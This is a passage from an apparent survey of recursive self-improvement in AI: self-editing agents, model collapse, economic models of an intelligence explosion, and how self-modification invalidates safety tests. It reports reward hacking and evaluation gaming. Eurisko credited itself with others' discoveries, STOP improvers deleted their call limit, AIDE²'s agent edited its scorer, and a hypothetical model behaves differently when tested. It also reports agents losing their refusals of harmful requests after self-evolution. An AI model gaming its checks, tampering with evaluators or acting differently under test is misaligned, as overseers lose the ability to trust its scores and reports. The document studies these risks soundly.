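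Such proofs are infeasible for a language model. To prove that a new instruction would improve its timetables, the district's model would need a formal description of the requests that schools will send and of how its billions of weights will respond to them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly helpful change, adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A system that required proof would avoid bad rewrites but would probably never make a good one. Practical systems therefore accept changes that improve test results, so they sometimes accept a change that scored better only by luck.

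Douglas Lenat had already tried self-modification without proofs in the early 1980s, with a program called Eurisko. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could rewrite them, including the ones it used to write new heuristics. With its help, Lenat won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982. But he had to sift its ideas himself, and in each field it eventually stopped making discoveries. He went on to Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which suggests he thought such programs needed knowledge more than freedom to change themselves.

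### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) start with a short program called an improver. The improver prompts GPT-4 for several better versions of some other program and returns the one that scores highest. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. GPT-4's weights never change.

STOP scores an improver I by the programs it produces:

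score of I = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Each of the n tasks has a scoring function u and a starting solution s, and L is the language model. This directly measures how well an improver improves solutions, at least on ordinary tasks. In five runs on a puzzle about noisy strings of bits, GPT-4's improvers got better on average over one to three rounds. The improvers got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

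One improver from the GPT-4 runs also did better than the original on five tasks not used in those runs. On one of them, satisfying random logical formulas, its solutions scored 75.1% and the original's scored 21.2%. On another, an assignment problem, the difference was only 22.1% to 20.6%. So STOP produced a better improver of other programs. Zelikman and colleagues caution that such an improver need not be better at improving itself, which compounding depends on.

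The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to testing that. It is a coding agent that edits its own code and archives its versions. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version analyses its own test logs, proposes a new feature and builds it. The system then tests the new version on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language models stayed frozen, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

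In a control run, the original agent wrote every modification. The full system, which let later versions write them, did better. This is the right comparison, and the result is fairly good evidence that better coding agents also made better changes to agents. But the compute per iteration isn't fixed, since a later agent may make more model calls for each change. The full system's higher final score could also come from an advantage that appeared early and then stopped growing.

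Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's coding score indicates how well it can modify itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that it guides the search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People also set fixed rules for the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its choice of parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the modification procedure itself editable.

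AIDE² applies the idea to research agents, which improve machine-learning code by running experiments. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days with every language model frozen. An outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent's code. Each rewritten agent had the same dollar budget per task, and its final grade came from data it never saw. Seven rewrites beat the previous best, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

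Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the same agent, which staff at Weco AI had developed over two years, did all the editing in this run, so the run is an example of a fixed improver that keeps searching. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, which made the average across all three runs 4.3, about what 100 unrelated attempts would give. This comparison is rough because some rewrites crashed and got no grade. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's own agent on four outside benchmarks, which is better evidence that the gains are real.

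Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether improvements compound, in what they call the ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps was the outer agent in three new runs, and the staff's agent was the outer agent in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the staff's agent. Runs with the discovered agent got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but they consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

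Matching two years of human work is still impressive. But the staff's agent is a demanding baseline, and no third set of runs used the original inner agent as the improver. Such runs would show whether the loop had made that agent a better improver.

### Loops that also change the weights

In multi-agent self-supervision (MASS), the improved model's weights carry over to the next cycle. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a model with 27 billion weights in three roles. As a worker, it divided research tasks among copies of itself and carried them out. As an optimiser, it wrote the workflow, a text that tells the copies what to do and what to report. As an evaluator, it chose between the results. After the workflow had improved, the model trained on its own best work and began again with the same tools around it.

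They ran two cycles. On three research tasks kept out of training, two outside models judging the work preferred the first updated model to the original in 53.9% of decided comparisons, and the second to the first in 60.8%. The higher second figure may indicate acceleration, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Scores improved on four public research benchmarks, though one rose only from 0.473 to 0.482. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

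Lee and colleagues also tested the optimiser separately from the worker. The original model carried out workflows written by the updated model and workflows it had written itself, and the judges preferred the results of the updated model's workflows in 64% of comparisons. The worker was the same each time, so its skill can't explain the difference. This is direct evidence that the model was a better improver after one cycle. However, the comparison used only 12 tasks, and the updated model had trained on its own successful work on eight of them, so it may have learned what works on those tasks more than how to design workflows in general. The model's agreement with outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, so most of its improvement as an evaluator came in the first cycle.

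*Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach by freezing part of the improver. Its model both draws and reads charts. The loop finds errors in the model's drawings, runs programs to produce correct charts of the kind it got wrong, and trains the model on them. On the harder of two levels, the full loop was 2.3% ahead of a version with a frozen chart reader after the third round. It led a version that diagnosed the model's errors only once by 3.1% after the third round and 3.7% after the fourth. Keeping the improver up to date therefore helped only modestly.

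*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the most ambitious design. It combines three kinds of change: making new training data from the system's own experience, editing its scaffold and training its weights. One controller orders these changes and rewrites the method for proposing each kind, and a second controller revises the first one's policy. The same model fills every role, with no stronger teacher, and a sealed evaluator scores the results. According to Zhang and Li, the system retrains from the base model each time, so earlier training helps later rounds through the records and the scaffold.

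Tan and colleagues write that capability compounds across rounds in this design. They test it on programming and on science questions with fixed answers. Higher scores on these tests would show that the system solves problems better, but not that the revised controllers are better at making improvements than the original ones. Showing that would require running both from the same starting point on the same budget. Zhang and Li leave the same question open for their self-editing model, since they report no comparison with a fixed editor.

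### How a loop makes itself worse

A system that learns from its own output can also get steadily worse, because each generation inherits the errors of the last. Suppose the district times 100 room changes, which vary with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. An estimate of the average will typically be off by 2/√100 = 0.2 minutes. If a model then simulates 100 room changes around its estimate, and a new model learns only from those, it adds another error of about 0.2 minutes. After t rounds the typical error is

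0.2 × √t

so by round 25 it is a full minute. If every model instead learns from the original measurements and all the simulated ones, round t contributes only one part in t of the data, and the typical error never exceeds

0.2 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.26 minutes

*Context Collapse* (2026) proves the same pattern for linear regression, where the error grows without limit if each round replaces the data, but it stays bounded if the data accumulate. Keeping the old data stops the decline, but it doesn't make the estimate better than the original measurements allowed.

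*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) measured such a decline in four programming models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. One version of the loop used no filter. Others used an external filter, which checked either that a program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, the model filtered the programs by its own scores. The table gives success rates on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, with the best filter of each type.

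| Model | At the start | No filter | External filter | Model's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs external verification, but their results only partly support this. No filter prevented the decline, and on this test the models' own filters finished ahead of the external ones for three of the four models. On another set of problems, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter at all. The external filters worked as designed. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the compile check ran, compared with 33.4% of unfiltered ones. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer, which these filters could not detect.

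Strozzi's filter was much stricter, and his loop did not collapse. His model wrote short programs to transform text, and an interpreter checked each one exactly, including on examples the model had not seen. Only correct programs entered the training data. In one series of rounds, the share of easier tasks the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points and then by 2.3. On harder tasks it rose by 3.2 and then 3.9. The chart-drawing experiment showed a similar difference between weak and strong checks. Training the model on the better of two images it had made added 0.5% on the easier level, while training it on charts that a program had drawn correctly added 8.6%. So the check has to contain information about the task, not just come from outside the model.

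Loss of diversity is harder to notice because the usual score may still be rising. In the example of the room changes, suppose each model also estimates the variance from its 100 simulated cases by averaging their squared distances from their mean. That estimate is 1% too low on average, so after 100 rounds of replacing the data, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value. Unusually slow room changes would gradually disappear from the simulations. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) argues that recursive self-training mainly affects a language model's confidence, which can change while its knowledge stays much the same.

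Strozzi's exact checker did not prevent this narrowing. In all four series he ran, the trained model did better than the original with eight attempts at each task, but worse with 64. He concludes that the training amplified existing abilities and did not compound. Losing rare ideas is a serious problem for a self-improving system, because the next round may need one of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine protects against this by keeping weaker agents in the archive, and it did better than a version that always built on its latest agent. People wrote the search rule that provides this protection, and the agents couldn't change it.

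The remaining danger is that a system improves its score without getting better at the task. Eurisko once produced a heuristic that raised its own value by adding its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. In early versions of STOP, the limit on model calls was part of the improver's prompt, and later improvers deleted it. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limit into the scoring function. When a model grades its own work, a rising grade may mean only that the grader has become more lenient. Song and colleagues saw this in one of their filters, whose acceptance scores rose while the programs got worse. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that repeatedly revise their answers.

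AIDE² used one set of scores to guide each agent's work and a hidden set to decide which agent survived. Srikanth and colleagues checked for cheating on a separate kind of task, speeding up small programs that run on graphics processors. They looked for programs that were fast in isolation but lost that advantage in real use. The share of such programs fell from 55% (21 of 38) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one. The hidden scores probably helped, though the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall.

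The final agent had also changed part of the evaluation. One scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. The repair was sensible, but an agent with that access could also tamper with the scoring, and either change could raise its grade without making it better at research. A later comparison of improvers should therefore use an evaluator that neither version can edit.

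Good evaluators of this kind exist mainly where a machine can check the answer. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems relied on such checks. They counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of the loops checked results with a test or known answer, a simulation, or the reproduction of a published result. Eight fields had no loop. Economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy stood out because models already know a lot about them, but judging practical work in these fields takes an expert. Even experts may disagree about whether the latest version is better.

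## Judge whether self-improving research could accelerate on fixed hardware

A system's progress can slow even if it gets better at improving itself every round, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. People worry most about AI systems taking over all AI research while the number of chips stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call a runaway version of this a "software intelligence explosion" in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

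They use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including learning methods, scaffolds and training data. An explosion of this kind would keep compute fixed but might rely on new data, which the title question rules out.

### Why some people expect an abrupt gain

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that it may not if ideas become harder to find. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first.

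In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. Much of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar overall structure, but only humans can do science. Natural selection produced this difference in a few million years, with no sign that each further gain took vastly more selection than the last. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns to better cognitive design probably don't fall off steeply.

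*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the scenario that Yudkowsky and others had in mind, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, still takes this scenario seriously. He expects language models to plateau, according to the introduction to Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025), and thinks the danger lies in a new learning method closer to the brain's.

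The brain is the best reason to think such a method could exist. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what a brain does, though his range of estimates was very wide. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same amount used to train the timetabling model, which can do little else. But this leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain's starting design. The comparison suggests that a much better learning method is possible, but it doesn't show how much research it would take to find one.

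*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a capability gain that might already be available. A language model knows a great deal and learns quickly from its context, but it has no mechanism for storing what it learns there in its weights. If researchers built one, and no other major obstacle appeared, generally capable AI could arrive sooner than most people expect.

The essay's most striking evidence comes from the memory blocks that Behrouz and colleagues designed for Hope. They had a model learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, from material in its context. Without the blocks, the model forgot most of what it had learned of the first language after learning the second. With three levels of memory, it translated the first almost as well as if it had never seen the second.

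That is a real advance in retention, but the test was small, and the overhang argument depends on more than retention. A model that learned on the job would learn from the job's documents, corrections and results, which are new data. Its operator would also lose much of the efficiency of processing many users' requests together, because each user would need different weights. And the ability may start out weak and improve over several years, as in-context learning did.

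Byrnes's new method and a solution to continual learning would each be a single large gain, and people could find either one without a loop of self-improving research. Whether AI systems could then keep making gains on the same chips is a separate question.

### Why others expect many small gains first

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, made by different people and useful for particular tasks. One project therefore can't easily pull far ahead, because it would have to match the contributions of thousands of others by itself. However, in *Economics of the Singularity*, also from 2008, he suggested that another change as large as the industrial revolution could shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He doubted that such rapid growth would happen inside one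 system while everyone else made no progress.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will already have sped up research, so the excellent one will start from a higher level and add less than it would have if it had come first.

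Christiano also questioned the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a modest change in their brains could have large effects on both. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would normally find such a gain before it grew very large. His "slow" scenario is still fast, since he expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within one.

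The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, suggests how small the steps can be. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight processors. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% each. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

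The speedrun shows that software can improve a great deal on the same hardware. But it doesn't hold all compute fixed, because contributors could run as many experiments as they liked before submitting one. The steps also average 4.4%, but a few could have been much larger.

The longer history includes at least two large advances, the transformer and the better way of dividing compute that Gundlach and colleagues identified. But both helped most at large scale, so a laboratory with a small fixed supply of compute would have gained much less. This weighs against expecting a sudden gain on fixed hardware from the kind of research that has worked so far. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's scenario, which involves a different learning method.

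### A model of research that speeds itself up

Forethought introduces the growth argument with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

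If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the result reverses, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months.

In the standard model, A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful thinking it gets from a fixed set of chips. R is the total amount of research done so far. Two equations connect them:

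A = R^r

rate of research = A^α

The number r is how many times the software level A doubles when research R doubles. The number α measures how much research speeds up when the software improves. At α = 1, doubling the software level doubles the speed of research, while at α = 0, better software does not speed up research.

For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Research has meanwhile become 2^α times as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

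time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − α)

Progress accelerates if this ratio is below 1, which happens when r × α is greater than 1.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. If α = 1, research runs twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If α = 0.5, research runs only 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.26 times as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take one month.

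| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.89 months | 1.26 months |
| Third doubling | 0.79 months | 1.59 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.35 months | 8.0 months |
| Time until software is 64 times as good | 4.6 months | 11.5 months |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times as good | 6.3 months | 34.9 months |

In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinitely good software after a little over nine months. Real software would reach physical limits first, so r must eventually fall. Forethought sees no reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

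The slowing case also produces 64-fold better software within a year. Epoch AI's central estimate of ordinary progress is tenfold a year, and at that rate the same improvement would take nearly two years. So a slowing loop could still improve software fast enough to matter for safety.

Much of that speed comes from the assumption that the first doubling takes a month. Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two by greatly enlarging the research workforce. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. Automation could cause one large acceleration at the start, even if every later doubling takes longer. But if the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds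 of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### How well research pays off

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, and in its computer vision study it measured effort by the number of researchers. Forethought collected the results.

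| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

Even for computer vision alone, the estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. The estimate also describes the compute needed to train a system, while the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

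Forethought then raised the estimates for two reasons. Techniques applied after training add to the gains from better training, and efficiency figures don't fully capture the value of new abilities. Each could plausibly raise r by up to a factor of two, so Forethought's best guess for r was between 1 and 4. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they greatly affect the conclusion.

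All the historical estimates come from years in which computers were also getting faster and cheaper. If the extra hardware caused some of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Suppose software triples in efficiency each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only the researchers gives r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6. Now suppose the compute used for experiments also grows fourfold each year and contributes as much as the researchers do. Research effort then grows by a factor of √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 each year, and r falls to about 1.06.

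For this reason, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is constant. That range already accounts for limited chips, so it should be paired with α = 1. A smaller α would count the chip limit twice.

### Whether better software can replace experiments

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments run on chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which increases the supply of thinking. α depends on how far that extra thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power.

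Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research compute K and thinking L matter equally at the start, the amount of effective research is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). The table shows how much research gets done as thinking increases and K stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited thinking |
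|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times the research | 30 times | Unlimited |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | Unlimited |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

In the bottom row, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. In the middle row, α stays at exactly 0.5, but in the other rows it changes as thinking becomes more plentiful, rising towards 1 when σ is above 1 and falling towards 0 when σ is below 1. The model with a constant α is therefore a simplification and may be a poor guide to what happens after many doublings.

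Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by shifting spending heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

That method gave σ = 2.58, well above 1. But larger models may need larger experiments, so the researchers made a second estimate based on the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best model. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive compared with wages, and σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

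The first estimate makes a software explosion plausible and the second very nearly rules it out. Both come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This weakens the second estimate in particular, because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and the data can't show what happens when it does. The researchers acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

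Researchers can get more research out of a fixed number of chips. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work more on scaffolds and prompts, which need little computing power. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

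Running smaller experiments may help less than it seems. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. This speeds up research, but if the thousandfold advantage stays constant, it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. It would contribute to acceleration only if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. There is reason to doubt they would, because the transformer's advantage would have looked modest in small experiments.

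Another obstacle is that training each new generation can take months. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought also suggests that systems might improve by modifying parts of existing models, without retraining. Self-written weight edits are an early example, but the published ones mostly bring out abilities the model already had, and nobody knows whether such edits could sustain a long series of research advances.

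In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out how much the delay matters. His model has a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic. It is the boost an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if this number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

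Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months. The effect of a small extra improvement can then grow by at most half every six months, however fast the research goes. If each generation took one month, the effect could grow about 130-fold in a year. So a reproduction number above 1 would not by itself produce a jump within days if new models still took months to train.

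Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, cutting the improvable part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of its processors' capacity can at most double its efficiency on them.

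AI may also get much better at research tasks with quick, checkable results without improving as much elsewhere. A system that was excellent at making training programs run faster would help with one stage of AI research, but it might be no better at choosing research questions or running a school.

Estimates of the overall chances vary accordingly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. In a more cautious 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill conclude that the evidence for accelerating returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, because it rests on weak data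 and poorly specified models.

### What the laboratories' figures imply

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI software and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives r ≈ 1. Progress would then accelerate only if doubling software at least doubled research effort.

They express this as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling of software adds about 4.5 points, so research effort would have to rise by about 15% per point to keep doublings from slowing down. Anthropic staff estimated in early 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and the best available Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. In the standard model, this corresponds to α ≈ 0.56, and each doubling would take about 1.35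 times as long as the last.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for software, and an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The table shows how r × α changes, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

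| Assumption | r | α | r × α |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimate | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| The gain applies to a third of research effort | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both changes | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one of the four combinations gives acceleration, but nobody has good enough data to rule it out. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two researchers call their calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The share of research that AI can help with is also growing, so α is probably growing too.

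The productivity figure comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Its other evidence is also self-reported. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

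In one of Anthropic's more research-like tests, Claude has to make a program for training a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. AI is most likely to improve quickly at work like this, which has a fixed goal and an exact measure of success.

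In a more open test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and the results of training on correct answers, while two people recovered 23% in about a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

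AI systems seem to be improving more slowly at choosing what to do next. Anthropic asked Claude for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

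In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. The ratings behind these figures came from Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This fits the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, where Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

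OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. That is an important milestone if OpenAI's measurements are right. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so the system is still far from doing research without them.

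None of these figures shows what would happen on fixed hardware, because the laboratories keep adding compute. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from close to zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. That rate would come to $150,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days.

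If research at these companies speeds up, the extra compute may be the cause. Burtsev shows that more compute can raise the pace of progress without making it self-amplifying. Conversely, a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may at first grow too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress.

An experiment could separate the two by giving matched research teams the same chips, the same budget for running AI and the same problems, with some teams using the newest model and others an older one. If the newer model represented one doubling of software and its teams got 1.5 times as much research done, α would be log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58. Varying the supply of chips as well would show the extent to which better models can replace chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour and compute in a similar way, but note that this would be expensive. As a cheaper start, they suggest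 asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

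## Re-evaluate a system that keeps changing

A self-modification can invalidate an earlier safety test even if it barely improves the system's ability. Suppose the school district asked its timetabling model 200 times why a particular teacher was absent, and the model refused to answer every time. That result applies to the model with the weights, notes and tools it had that day. If an edit later raises the model's timetabling score by two points, the district can't know whether the model still refuses until it repeats the test.

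### Why a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps updating its weights from users' reactions. The essay gives three ways the test results could go out of date within six months, even if no user is malicious. The assistant could learn how to attack software from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss it. It could learn to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It could also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

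The same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so an update meant to improve one can damage the other. The essay treats saved notes differently because they are easier to delete. But several experiments show that notes alone can change how safely a system behaves, so the system also needs new tests when its notes change.

### Safeguards can weaken without an attack

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after several kinds of self-modification. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through real software bugs three times and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when those strategies were in its context, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references and make its own decisions raised the rate only to 66.9%.

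In another experiment, a search procedure redesigned how a system wrote code. The best design made three attempts and kept one, much like the timetabling model's note to draft five timetables and keep the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which could be the more dangerous one when the request was harmful.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on coding tasks the models wrote themselves, and found that all of them had become less safe. Subsequent safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, but not to its original level.

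The notes might have done harm just by lengthening the context, which can distract a model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by replacing the notes with ordinary instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web-browsing tasks without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the ordinary instructions, so most of the increase came from the content of the notes rather than their length.

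The researchers tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, and every model did worse on every set once it had notes from earlier tasks, all of them harmless. They attribute this to the notes recording how to get things done but rarely when to decline. Also saving examples of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user. Those that changed themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. The agents that changed themselves also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none.

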